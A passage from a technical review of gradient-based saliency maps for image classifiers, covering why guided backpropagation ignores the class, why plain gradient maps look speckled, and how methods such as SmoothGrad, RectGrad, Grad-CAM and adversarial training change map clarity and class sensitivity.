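As a made-up example, suppose the object occupies the first of three positions, the positive half is (6, 5, 5), and the negative half is (−5, −5, −5). The object has 42% of the energy in the positive half and 33% in the negative half. Their sum is (1, 0, 0), which has all of its energy on the object. A rule that keeps only the positive half never performs this subtraction. This is also consistent with the success of contrastive maps, which perform the subtraction at the end.

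Shu did not test guided backpropagation, and used only the highest-scoring class on photographs of birds and pets. The experiment therefore shows that cancellation separates an object from its background, but not that it separates one object from another. Shu also trained the corrections to reconstruct the input image, which may account for some of the scene in each channel's picture. However, the corrections can only rescale and shift a whole plane of values, so they cannot add details missing from the derivatives.

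### Recovering the image or showing what the network used

The theories largely agree on the mechanism. In all of them, a method becomes insensitive to the class when it prevents negative contributions from cancelling positive ones. They disagree more about what the resulting pictures mean. Nie and colleagues write that guided backpropagation and deconvolution only recover the image, fully or partly, which is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. Zheng and colleagues hold that the same maps reflect the input information the network uses to decide.

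Both statements go further than the evidence. The experiments with partly trained networks show that a guided map does depend on the network, since the learned convolutional filters determine how much of the background the map contains. But if the map for "Persian cat" is the same as the map for "King Charles spaniel", it can't identify the evidence for either class. At most, it shows which parts of the image remain after the convolutional layers and are available to the layers that determine the class.

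Even this claim is better supported for some methods than for others. For Deep Taylor Decomposition and the positive-only version of LRP, the insensitivity follows from a theorem that covers trained weights, as long as its conditions hold and the network is deep enough. For guided backpropagation and deconvolution, the theorems cover only random weights, and the evidence for trained networks is experimental. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists the finding that guided maps hardly depend on a network's weights as an empirical result, not a theorem. A trained network with few, concentrated positive weights could be an exception, and the only such networks tested so far are those Zheng and colleagues made by deleting nearly all the weights in the top layers.

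## Why does the plain gradient map look noisy?

A plain gradient map looks speckled because it gives the exact slope of the logit at every pixel, and in a deep ReLU network these slopes vary erratically from pixel to pixel. But much of the pattern depends on the network's random initial weights, and it mostly describes the effect of very fine-grained changes, which viewers rarely ask about. Researchers have not settled how to interpret the noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

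### A function made of linear pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as no unit switches on or off, the logit is a linear function of the pixels, so its gradient is constant. When a change to the image switches a unit, the gradient jumps.

In the small network with two pixels and three hidden units, the image (2, 1) has the gradient (2, −1). When the second pixel becomes brighter than the first, the third unit switches on and the gradient changes to (2, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 0). The images (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) look alike and have almost the same logit (1.02 and 1.00), but the gradient map marks the second pixel only in the first image.

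Large networks have far more of these boundaries. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) cite earlier work showing that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with a network's depth, and that the number of jumps in the gradient grows with it.

Jumps in the gradient from one image to another don't by themselves explain speckle within a single map. Within one region of input space, the network is a linear model, and its weights can vary smoothly or erratically across the image.

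The speckle in a gradient correctly describes how the logit responds to fine-grained changes in the image, such as the one that made VGG-16 classify a panda as a "busby". It hardly matters for broad changes, such as a change in lighting. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the gradient (3, −1, 3, −1), which smoothing turns into (1, 1, 1, 1). Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.4, and the smoothed gradient predicts the same. Brightening the first and third by 0.1 and darkening the other two by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.8, but the smoothed gradient predicts no change.

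### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues studied why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks that turn one number into another, with 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slope showed what they call "shattering". It looked like white noise, and the slope at one input gave practically no information about the slope at the next.

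Balduzzi and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that the gradient is a sum over all routes through active units. Two inputs share a route only if every unit along it is active for both. They assume that half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both inputs of a pair. Each layer then halves the fraction of one input's active routes that are also active for the other, so after L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

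Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, slow this down. The correlation after L layers becomes (3/4)^L, or about 0.06 after ten layers. If the network also has batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For a 100-layer network with both, the theory gives a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales each layer's contribution down to a tenth.

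Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 photographs. As depth increased, the gradients for a batch of images became more like unrelated random vectors, and this happened much faster in networks without skip connections.

The theory covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. It also assumes pairs of inputs that share only a quarter of their active units, while two nearly identical photographs share far more. Most importantly, it compares gradients at different inputs rather than neighbouring pixels in one map. Shattering can therefore explain why a small change to a photograph produces a different speckle pattern, but it doesn't explain why the map is speckled.

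### How much depends on the starting weights

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much of a gradient map stays the same when a network is retrained. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 from different random weights on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. All reached a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 30 gradient maps at every pixel, then divided the length of μ by the length of σ.

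This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the part that varied between networks was about 70% larger than the part they had in common. Across VGG19, ResNet18 and ResNet101, on Imagenette and CIFAR-10, the average for gradient maps ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. (Thirty completely unrelated maps would give about 1/√30 ≈ 0.18, since their average is never exactly zero.)

If the ratio is r, the common part accounts for about r²/(1 + r²) of a typical map's sum of squares, which is 26% for r = 0.59. The maps of two equally good networks for the same photograph would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26.

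These figures show that retraining on the correct labels also changes most of the gradient map, a comparison the data randomization test lacked. Adebayo and colleagues used different networks and measures, so one result can't be subtracted from the other, but a large change after shuffling the labels is weaker evidence of sensitivity to the training labels than it first appears.

Some of the variation comes from the random order in which the network sees the training images. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet18 the same starting weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. They also trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, 20 for each design. Wider layers raised the ratio, roughly with the square root of the width, and more layers lowered it. Adding either ReLUs or max-pooling caused a large drop. But the sharp corner of the ReLU is apparently not essential. A VGG19 with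 softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU, scored 0.585 on Imagenette, almost the same as ResNet18 with ReLUs.

Most other methods were not much steadier. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, and the perturbation methods LIME and SHAP stayed below 1. Only Grad-CAM exceeded 1, reaching 3.17 at the last convolutional layer of ResNet101. Woerl and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation.

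Each map may still describe its own network correctly, because networks with different weights compute different functions even if they are equally accurate. Woerl and colleagues conclude that saliency maps tend to capture information about the model rather than about the phenomenon it models. The variation between maps is noise for a researcher who trains a classifier to learn which features of a tissue sample predict a tumour's growth, but it is part of what the map should show an engineer who wants to check one particular network before using it. Averaging over 30 networks raises the ratio about 5.5 times, but the average map no longer describes any one of them.

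With very little data, a network's starting weights can almost entirely determine which features its gradients select. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select molecular features linked to heat stress in corals. Between training runs with different random seeds, the selections agreed no better than chance, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. The index was higher, 0.13 to 0.30, for networks that shared their starting weights but learned from different samples. Coarser comparisons of image maps seem more reliable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions instead of pixels, and most of its correlations between models were highly stable across seeds.

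### Grain from max-pooling

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the fine grain to another part of the network, the max-pooling layers. Max-pooling passes each window's gradient back only to the position that held the maximum. If two neighbouring windows of two positions each receive a gradient of 4, max-pooling might pass back 4, 0, 0, 4, while average pooling would pass back 2, 2, 2, 2.

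In ResNet-50, the gradient had a checkerboard pattern after max-pooling, and its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar trend, so training is not the cause. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling clearly reduced this high-frequency content. VGG-16 behaved similarly.

This weakens the idea that all the speckle reflects what the network has learned. The zeros are still part of the true derivative, because slightly changing a value that isn't the maximum doesn't change the output. But tiny differences between neighbours can determine which position holds the maximum, and Muzellec and colleagues regard the resulting high frequencies as artefacts.

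### Replacing the ReLU with smoother units

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, attribute the grain mainly to the ReLU. To measure it, they use the Fourier transform, which writes a map as a sum of waves. Broad waves cross the image once or twice, and the finest alternate between neighbouring pixels. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, averaged over all directions, the expected frequency is

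EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω.

A map with half its power at 10 cycles per image and half at 50 would have an expected frequency of 30 cycles. Mehrpanah and colleagues replace the scores in each map with their ranks before the transform, so the map's overall strength doesn't affect the result.

They then replaced the ReLU with softplus,

softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^(βx)) / β,

which approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)). With β = 0.9, a unit with input −1 lets through 29% of the backward signal and a unit with input +1 lets through 71%, where the ReLU would let through 0% and 100%. Units therefore fade in and out instead of switching.

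The experiment used Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two image sizes, counted as four datasets. The networks had three to five layers, with no skip connections or batch normalization, and differed only in β. Averaged over ten training runs per dataset, the expected frequency rose with β on all four. In a separate comparison of explanation methods on Imagenette, the gradient map's expected frequency was almost half as large with β = 0.9 as with ReLUs (.202 against .390, both scaled by 10,000). The plots of the repeated runs show a smaller effect, with a reduction of roughly a quarter at most on Imagenette.

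This is good evidence that the shape of the unit affects how grainy the map looks, because nothing else in the design differed. To keep the networks comparable, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a validation accuracy of 60% on Imagenette, 70% on CIFAR-10 and 80% on Fashion-MNIST. But when they let the Imagenette networks train for about 200 epochs, the smoother ones were less accurate. The less grainy map also comes from a different network, so it can't show what the original ReLU network relied on.

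In further tests, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that batch normalization made the grain much finer, skip connections made it slightly finer, and depth had little effect. The results on depth and skip connections seem to contradict those of Balduzzi and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things.

| Change to the network | Gradients at different inputs (Balduzzi and colleagues) | Maps from separately trained networks (Woerl and colleagues) | Grain within one map (Mehrpanah and colleagues) |
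|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | Less alike | Less alike | Little change |
| Skip connections added | More alike | Not isolated | Slightly finer |
| Smoother units | Not tested | Little change | Coarser |

The effect of the ReLU may also be limited to certain architectures. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), smooth units such as GELU and SiLU are the norm in new designs. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two vision transformers on Imagenette, the gradient map had an expected frequency of .239 with ReLU and .248 with GELU, the reverse of the order their theory predicts. They conclude that the transformer architecture matters more than the choice of unit.

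### From sharp changes to fine grain

Mehrpanah and colleagues also offer a theorem that connects jumps in the network's function to speckle in the gradient map. Under this theorem, the high-frequency tail of the network's spectrum, taken as the pixel values vary, is proportional to the high-frequency tail of the map's spectrum, taken across the image.

The proof treats the trained network as a kernel machine, whose output is a weighted sum of similarities between the given image and the training images. For ReLU networks, the similarity behaves much like the Laplace kernel e^(−|Δ|), where Δ is the difference between two inputs. This kernel has a sharp peak at Δ = 0, where its slope jumps from +1 to −1, while the slope of the Gaussian kernel e^(−Δ²) passes smoothly through zero.

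If we plot the brightness of the explained image and of one training image as two curves along a row of pixels, Δ changes sign wherever the curves cross. This sign change makes the gradient jump between two neighbouring pixels with the Laplace kernel, but not with the Gaussian kernel. A jump contains many high frequencies.

This argument has a gap, because it applies the kernel to each position separately. A kernel normally compares whole images, using the distance r = √(ΣΔᵢ²), where Δᵢ is the difference between the two images at pixel i. The derivative of e^(−r) with respect to pixel i is −e^(−r)·Δᵢ/r, and that of e^(−r²) is −2·e^(−r²)·Δᵢ. Both are proportional to Δᵢ, so across the image both are exactly as smooth as the difference between the two images, and neither kernel produces a jump at the crossing points. The proof also assumes that brightness varies continuously, and Mehrpanah and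 colleagues acknowledge that this rules out edges. The support for their claim therefore comes from the softplus experiments rather than the theorem.

### The explanation gap

Many methods make the gradient map smoother. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that such a method in effect explains a smoother substitute for the network, which they call a surrogate. This is literally true of SmoothGrad if the gradients keep their signs, since *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that their average over noisy inputs is the exact gradient of a smoothed model. It is not literally true if SmoothGrad averages absolute values, because that average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

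They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the network f and its surrogate f̃, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

The surrogate is usually unknown, so they estimate the gap using the change in expected frequency, ΔEF = |EF(gradient map) − EF(method's map)|. The table gives the expected frequency for several methods, with ΔEF in brackets, all scaled by 10,000. The small convolutional networks classify Imagenette, and the other two classify ImageNet.

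| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, softplus | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .390 (0) | .202 (0) | .263 (0) | .222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | .286 (.104) | .196 (.005) | .247 (.017) | .221 (.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | .396 (.007) | .205 (.003) | .253 (.010) | .221 (.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | .300 (.090) | .202 (0) | .294 (.031) | .222 (0) |
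| Grad-CAM | .293 (.097) | .177 (.025) | .133 (.130) | .181 (.041) |

(The preprint gives 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, a misprint that the conference version corrects.)

The trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness that Mehrpanah and colleagues see in such numbers follows from the definition. When a method lowers the expected frequency, the two numbers in its cell must add up to the gradient's value, as in .286 + .104 = .390. A smoother map would get a larger gap even if it described the network better.

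The estimate also does not depend on where the scores are. Take a map (1, 0, 0, 0) and move its bright pixel to get (0, 0, 1, 0). The squared difference between the maps is 2, as large as for any two unrelated maps of length 1, but both contain the same frequencies, so ΔEF is zero. ΔEF can therefore be zero for a map that marks the sky instead of the dog, a map with every sign reversed, or a map for the wrong class. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts and rotations as an advantage. It may be one for measuring grain, but it means ΔEF cannot measure faithfulness.

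Guided backpropagation has a gap of zero on both networks without ReLUs, which might look like perfect faithfulness. In fact its rule had nothing to act on. Captum, the software library that Mehrpanah and colleagues used for their ImageNet measurements, changes the backward pass only at ReLU modules. In a network with softplus or GELU units, its guided backpropagation simply returns the gradient map. The two transformers trained on Imagenette confirm this. With ReLU, guided backpropagation had an expected frequency of .253, against .239 for the gradient. With GELU, the values were almost identical, .247 and .248. (The paper's printed gaps for these two cases appear to be swapped.)

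On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation has a higher expected frequency than the gradient (.294 against .263), so it scores as more complex, although people generally find its maps clearer. Expected frequency measures fine grain, which a readable map can also have. Sharp outlines contain high frequencies, as does the grid-like texture that Nie and colleagues saw in guided maps of this network. Converting scores to ranks may also contribute to the higher expected frequency, because it makes tiny fluctuations in a nearly blank background as prominent as the object.

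Muzellec and colleagues tested whether smoothing makes a map less faithful, using a measure that doesn't depend on frequency. They added pixels to a blank image in the order of their scores, removed them from the full image in the same order, and recorded the class probability throughout. A map scores well if the probability rises quickly as pixels are added and falls quickly as they are removed. Removing the high frequencies from ResNet-50's gradient maps raised this score from 0.18 to 0.28, averaged over 1,280 ImageNet photographs. They had chosen how much to remove by maximising the same score on other photographs, which favours the filtered maps. They also hid random sets of pixels and measured how well the drop in the output matched those pixels' scores. Filtering made almost no difference to this second measure (0.39 instead of 0.40). So removing the high frequencies did not make the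 gradient map noticeably less faithful by either measure.

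## Can a map be made clearer and stay sensitive to the label?

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM give clearer maps than the plain gradient, and their maps still change with the class and the training labels. However, SmoothGrad removes only part of the speckle, and Grad-CAM loses nearly all fine detail. RectGrad produces much cleaner maps, but they are insensitive to the class. Training a network differently can also make its gradient map clearer, but most studies that do this have not tested how the map responds to labels.

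### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues attribute the speckle to derivatives that fluctuate sharply between images that look the same. They changed one photograph very slightly, moving along a line in the space of possible images. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly.

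If a single gradient is so unstable, a local average should mean more. SmoothGrad estimates it from n noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ M_c(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²),

where M_c is the gradient map for class c. In the small network with two pixels, the images (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) have the gradients (2, −1) and (1, 0), because the third unit switches on between them. With noise of σ = 0.1, that unit is active in 47% of the copies of the first image and 53% of the copies of the second. The averages are (1.53, −0.53) and (1.47, −0.47), so two nearly identical images now get nearly identical maps. Neither average is the slope at either image, though.

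On Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance between sharpness and structure with 10% to 20% noise, although the ideal level varied between images. They also saw diminishing returns from more copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses typical settings, with a σ of 10% of the pixel range and 50 copies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) raises the noise until the uncertainty of the network's predictions levels off, and adds copies until the average settles, which took about 256 per image. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging 50 copies reduces them to 1/√50, or 14%, of their original size, and averaging 256 reduces them to 6%, so most of the reduction comes from the first 50.

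The original evidence that SmoothGrad makes maps clearer comes from a visual comparison by Smilkov and colleagues, who found it consistently more coherent than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a random sample of images. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most.

SmoothGrad also separated two objects in the same image better than the other methods, again judged by eye. This is consistent with the random-logit test, where it was among the class-sensitive methods. Smilkov and colleagues also applied the procedure to guided backpropagation and got more coherent pictures, but averaging can't add information about the class to a method that lacks it, because if two classes have the same map for every noisy copy, they also have the same average.

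### Softening the backward pass

Fifty noisy copies require fifty backward passes. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) pursue the same idea with roughly one pass. Noise makes a unit active in some copies and inactive in others, so its ReLU is partly open on average. Their "soft pullback" leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the ReLU's on-off gate in the backward pass with a gradual one, such as Φ(y/τ), where y is the unit's input, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ sets the softness. With τ = 0.6, which they used for ReLUs, this gate lets through 5% of the signal for an input of −1 and 95% for an input of +1. They soften max-pooling in a similar way.

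Unlike guided backpropagation, this rule keeps negative signals, so positive and negative contributions can still cancel. The theories of why guided maps ignore the class therefore give no reason to expect the same failure here. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. For the second measure in the table, they used mosaics of several images.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Soft pullback |
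|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the map after a slight change to the image (lower is more stable) | 0.952 | 0.639 | 0.119 |
| Concentration on the chosen class in a mosaic (higher is better) | 0.634 | 0.640 | 0.746 |
| Similarity of the maps for the chosen class and a random class (lower is more class-specific) | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.062 |

The soft pullback is much more stable than SmoothGrad and concentrates more on the right class. The average similarity in the last row is close to zero for all three methods, but the scores are signed, so strong positive and negative similarities on different images could cancel out. The mosaic result is better evidence because it also shows whether the map marks the right place.

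Satkiewicz and colleagues also tried moving the image step by step in the direction of the soft pullback and using the total change as the map. The similarity between classes rose to 0.212. They suggest that different classes share some visual features, but a loss of class sensitivity could also raise the score.

### Deleting units that seem irrelevant

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* traces the noise to units that respond to the background. Background features stay active in all convolutional layers, and the gradient flows back through them. To test whether these features matter, the researchers outlined the object in 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and switched off the background activations in random order. On average, the correct class kept the highest logit throughout.

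They also pasted the same 10 by 10 patch of random pixels into a corner of every training image. Test accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 73.1%, but the gradient inside the patch was not zero. They concluded that the background gradient is uninformative.

The experiments don't quite establish this. A logit can fall a lot and still be the highest. The patch also never varied during training, so the network had no reason to learn to ignore changes in it. The network's output may therefore depend on those pixels, and if it does, a nonzero gradient there is correct even though the patch is useless for the task.

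RectGrad removes the supposedly irrelevant units during the backward pass. If a is a unit's activation and R is the signal that arrives from above, the rule is:

pass R on if a·R > τ, and otherwise pass on 0.

The threshold τ is a chosen percentile of a·R in each layer, typically the 98th. When τ is set between about the 20th and 80th percentiles, the map resembles guided backpropagation times the input, because most activations are zero, which makes τ zero. Above the 95th percentile, the maps of a butterfly show mainly the spots on its wings.

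The researchers compared methods on CIFAR-10 by replacing a share of the pixels with a constant value and training new networks on the altered images. In one test they replaced the highest-scoring pixels, which should make accuracy fall quickly, and in the other they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels, which should make it fall slowly. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method | Highest-scoring pixels replaced | Lowest-scoring pixels replaced |
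|---|---|---|
| Random choice of pixels | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

RectGrad is clearly the best at finding pixels that a classifier doesn't need, but it barely beats gradient times input at finding the most important ones. The gradient does no better than choosing pixels at random. Each score comes from newly trained networks, so the test shows which pixels are useful for the task, but the original network may have relied on different ones.

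The paper also describes RectGrad as class-sensitive, because its maps often changed greatly when a tiny adversarial alteration changed the predicted class. But such an alteration also changes which units are active, as in the panda experiment. When Sixt and colleagues switched only the class, with RectGrad set to the recommended 98th percentile, its maps barely changed.

The sixteen-filter example shows how a map can become cleaner without becoming more class-sensitive. For both classes, the positive signals reach active filters with a·R values of 1, 0.71 and 0.71. RectGrad with a threshold of 0.8 keeps only the filter at 0°, so the map is (1, 0) for both classes. RectGrad removes more of the positive signals than guided backpropagation does, but it doesn't restore the negative signals that distinguished the classes.

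### Making classes compete for each pixel

Gupta and Arora begin with gradient times input, whose pixel scores add up to the logit in a ReLU network without constant terms. In such a network, multiplying the image by λ multiplies the logit by λ, so S(λx) = λ·S(x). Differentiating by λ at λ = 1 gives

Σ xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ = S(x).

Each product can therefore be treated as a pixel's contribution to the class's logit. VGG-19 has constant terms, but Gupta and Arora found that the sum of the products still rose roughly in proportion to the logit.

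A pixel can be evidence for "cat" but stronger evidence for "dog". Gupta and Arora regard such pixels as incidental to the decision, and their competitive version of gradient times input removes them from the cat map. Suppose three pixels have the scores (3, 4, −1) for "cat" and (5, −2, −3) for "dog". The first pixel has a higher score for "dog", and the third has a more negative score for "dog", so the cat map sets both to zero and becomes (0, 4, 0). The dog map keeps all three scores.

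Unless scores tie, no pixel can have a positive score in the maps of two classes. The maps are therefore sure to differ, but they would differ even if all the gradients were random, so switching the class can't show whether the competition assigned each pixel to the right class.

The gain in clarity is small. On VGG-19, Gupta and Arora describe the maps as comparable in quality to gradient times input. They argue that competition between classes leaves most of a trained network's map intact because each class's scores are concentrated on a few pixels. If each class's scores fall on 20% of the pixels, two classes should overlap on only about 4%. But after training on shuffled labels, the map is nearly blank. The method needs one backward pass per class, or a thousand for an ImageNet network.

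### Stopping at the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM avoids the fine grain by never going back to the pixels. If A_k is the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer, the map for class c is

L_c = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k),

where α_k is the average of ∂S_c/∂A_k over all positions. Averaging over positions removes spatial fluctuations in the gradient, and the signal never passes through the early layers, where much of the speckle builds up.

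Grad-CAM's maps lose spatial detail. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each position on ResNet-50's final 7 by 7 grid covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The map can show that the network responded to the dog's side of the picture, but not whether it used the ears or the collar. At this scale, the maps still depend on the class, because the weights α_k keep their signs. They also changed when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels.

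*Grad-CAM* (2016) combines these coarse maps with fine-grained ones and calls the result both high-resolution and class-discriminative. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map G:

M_c = G · L_c, pixel by pixel.

Since G is nearly the same for every class, all the information about the class comes from L_c. For example, a four-pixel image could have G = (8, 2, 4, 6), with each half of the image corresponding to one position of the Grad-CAM map.

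| Class | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (8, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0.25, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 4, 6) | (0, 0, 0.67, 1) |
| Another breed of cat | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.25, 0, 0) |

The product still separates the cat from the dog because they are in different places. But it is the same for both breeds of cat, and the detail within each half depends only on G. A reader who sees sharp whiskers in the map for one breed may take them as evidence for that breed, although they are just as sharp in the map for the other. So the product is no more class-specific than the coarse map, even though it looks much more precise.

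Sixt and colleagues observed something similar in a version of LRP that uses a class-sensitive rule for the fully connected layers and an insensitive one for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the upper layers could change the brightness of whole regions but not which details the lower layers highlighted.

### Training the network to have clearer gradients

The remaining methods keep the formula for the gradient map but change the network, so the clearer map describes a different network, as it does with smoothed activations. The simplest of these methods is to add random noise to the training images. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made the maps clearer, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps.

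Instead of adding random noise to each training image, adversarial training searches for the small alteration that most increases the network's error, then trains on the altered image. If the score is linear with weights w, an adversary who may change every pixel by up to ε can lower the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, so training penalizes the network for every pixel it depends on.

This penalty favours sparse maps, in which a few pixels hold most of the score. Suppose two classes differ by 1.25 in the first pixel and by 1 in the second, and the network needs to separate their scores by 1. The weights (0.8, 0) and (0.49, 0.39) both achieve this. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.80 for the first pair and 0.88 for the second, so it is smaller for the sparse solution. If the attack is instead limited by the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, the corresponding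 values are 0.80 and 0.62, and the penalty is smaller when the weight is spread across both pixels.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend this argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and the attack shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects an optimal classifier that minimises the average Σ|∂S/∂xᵢ| plus a measure of complexity. The theorem covers a close variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain loss functions. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, stronger attacks during training gave sparser gradients, and even weak attacks that hardly affected accuracy had a visible effect. As the argument predicts, attacks limited by Euclidean length did not make the gradients sparser.

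A sparse map can still be unstable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added smoothing block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map A with a Gaussian filter, mixes the channels with a learned 1 by 1 convolution, and adds the result back to A. It comes after the first convolutional or residual block, to dampen rapid fluctuations before they reach later layers.

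They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. To measure instability, they altered each image slightly and compared the change in the map with the change in the logits. The figures are averages for the gradient map over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
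|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
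| Imagenette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more alike between clean and noisy images, but it increased their instability relative to the logits on all three datasets, so a map could change noticeably when the network's output hardly changed. Smoothing reversed most of this increase on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, which has the most realistic photographs of the three, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points and made the maps only slightly sparser.

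Bhusal and colleagues motivate their approach with a one-layer model whose score is H(w·x), where H is a smooth function. The score's gradient is H′(w·x)·w, so a less curved H makes the gradient change more slowly. But every gradient in this model is a multiple of w, so curvature changes only the strength or sign of the map. The model therefore can't explain why the pattern of a deep network's map changes from one image to the next.

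Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026), in *SaliencyDecor*, attribute the noise in saliency maps to features that carry the same information, which they think spreads the gradient over redundant directions. Their training method penalises correlations between features. It also hides the 25% of pixels with the smallest gradients and penalises the network if its prediction changes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, so making maps clearer doesn't have to lower accuracy.

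The maps looked sharper and more focused on the object. On MNIST, accuracy also fell faster when Karkehabadi and colleagues removed pixels in order of their scores, with an area under the curve of 3,707 instead of 5,353. They take this as evidence of better maps, but the two curves come from different networks. Accuracy would also fall faster in a network that is less robust to missing pixels, whatever the quality of its map.

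These training methods keep the true gradient, including its negative signals, so there is no obvious reason they would make the map insensitive to the class. But a sparser map that follows the object's outline could still look much the same for every class, and only a direct test could rule that out.

### How the methods compare

"Untested" marks a property that the studies of that method did not measure.

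| Method | Clarity | Class sensitivity | Training-label sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Speckled | High in most tests | Changes substantially |
| Guided backpropagation | Clear outlines | Almost none | Changes, but the object stays visible |
| SmoothGrad | Less speckle, judged by eye | Similar to the gradient | Changes substantially |
| Soft pullback | More coherent by eye, much more stable | Close to the gradient | Untested |
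| RectGrad | Very little background | Almost none | Untested |
| Competitive gradient times input | Similar to gradient times input | Guaranteed by the rule, so not informative | Map becomes nearly blank |
| Grad-CAM | Smooth but coarse | Present at the scale of its grid | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Sharp | No finer than Grad-CAM's | Unclear, since the detail comes from guided backpropagation |
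| Gradient map after adversarial training | Sparser, but only slightly on Imagenette | Untested | Untested |
| The same with feature-map smoothing | About as sparse, somewhat more stable | Untested | Untested |
| Gradient map after SaliencyDecor training | Sharper, judged by eye | Untested | Untested |

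## Are clear maps more useful to the people who read them?

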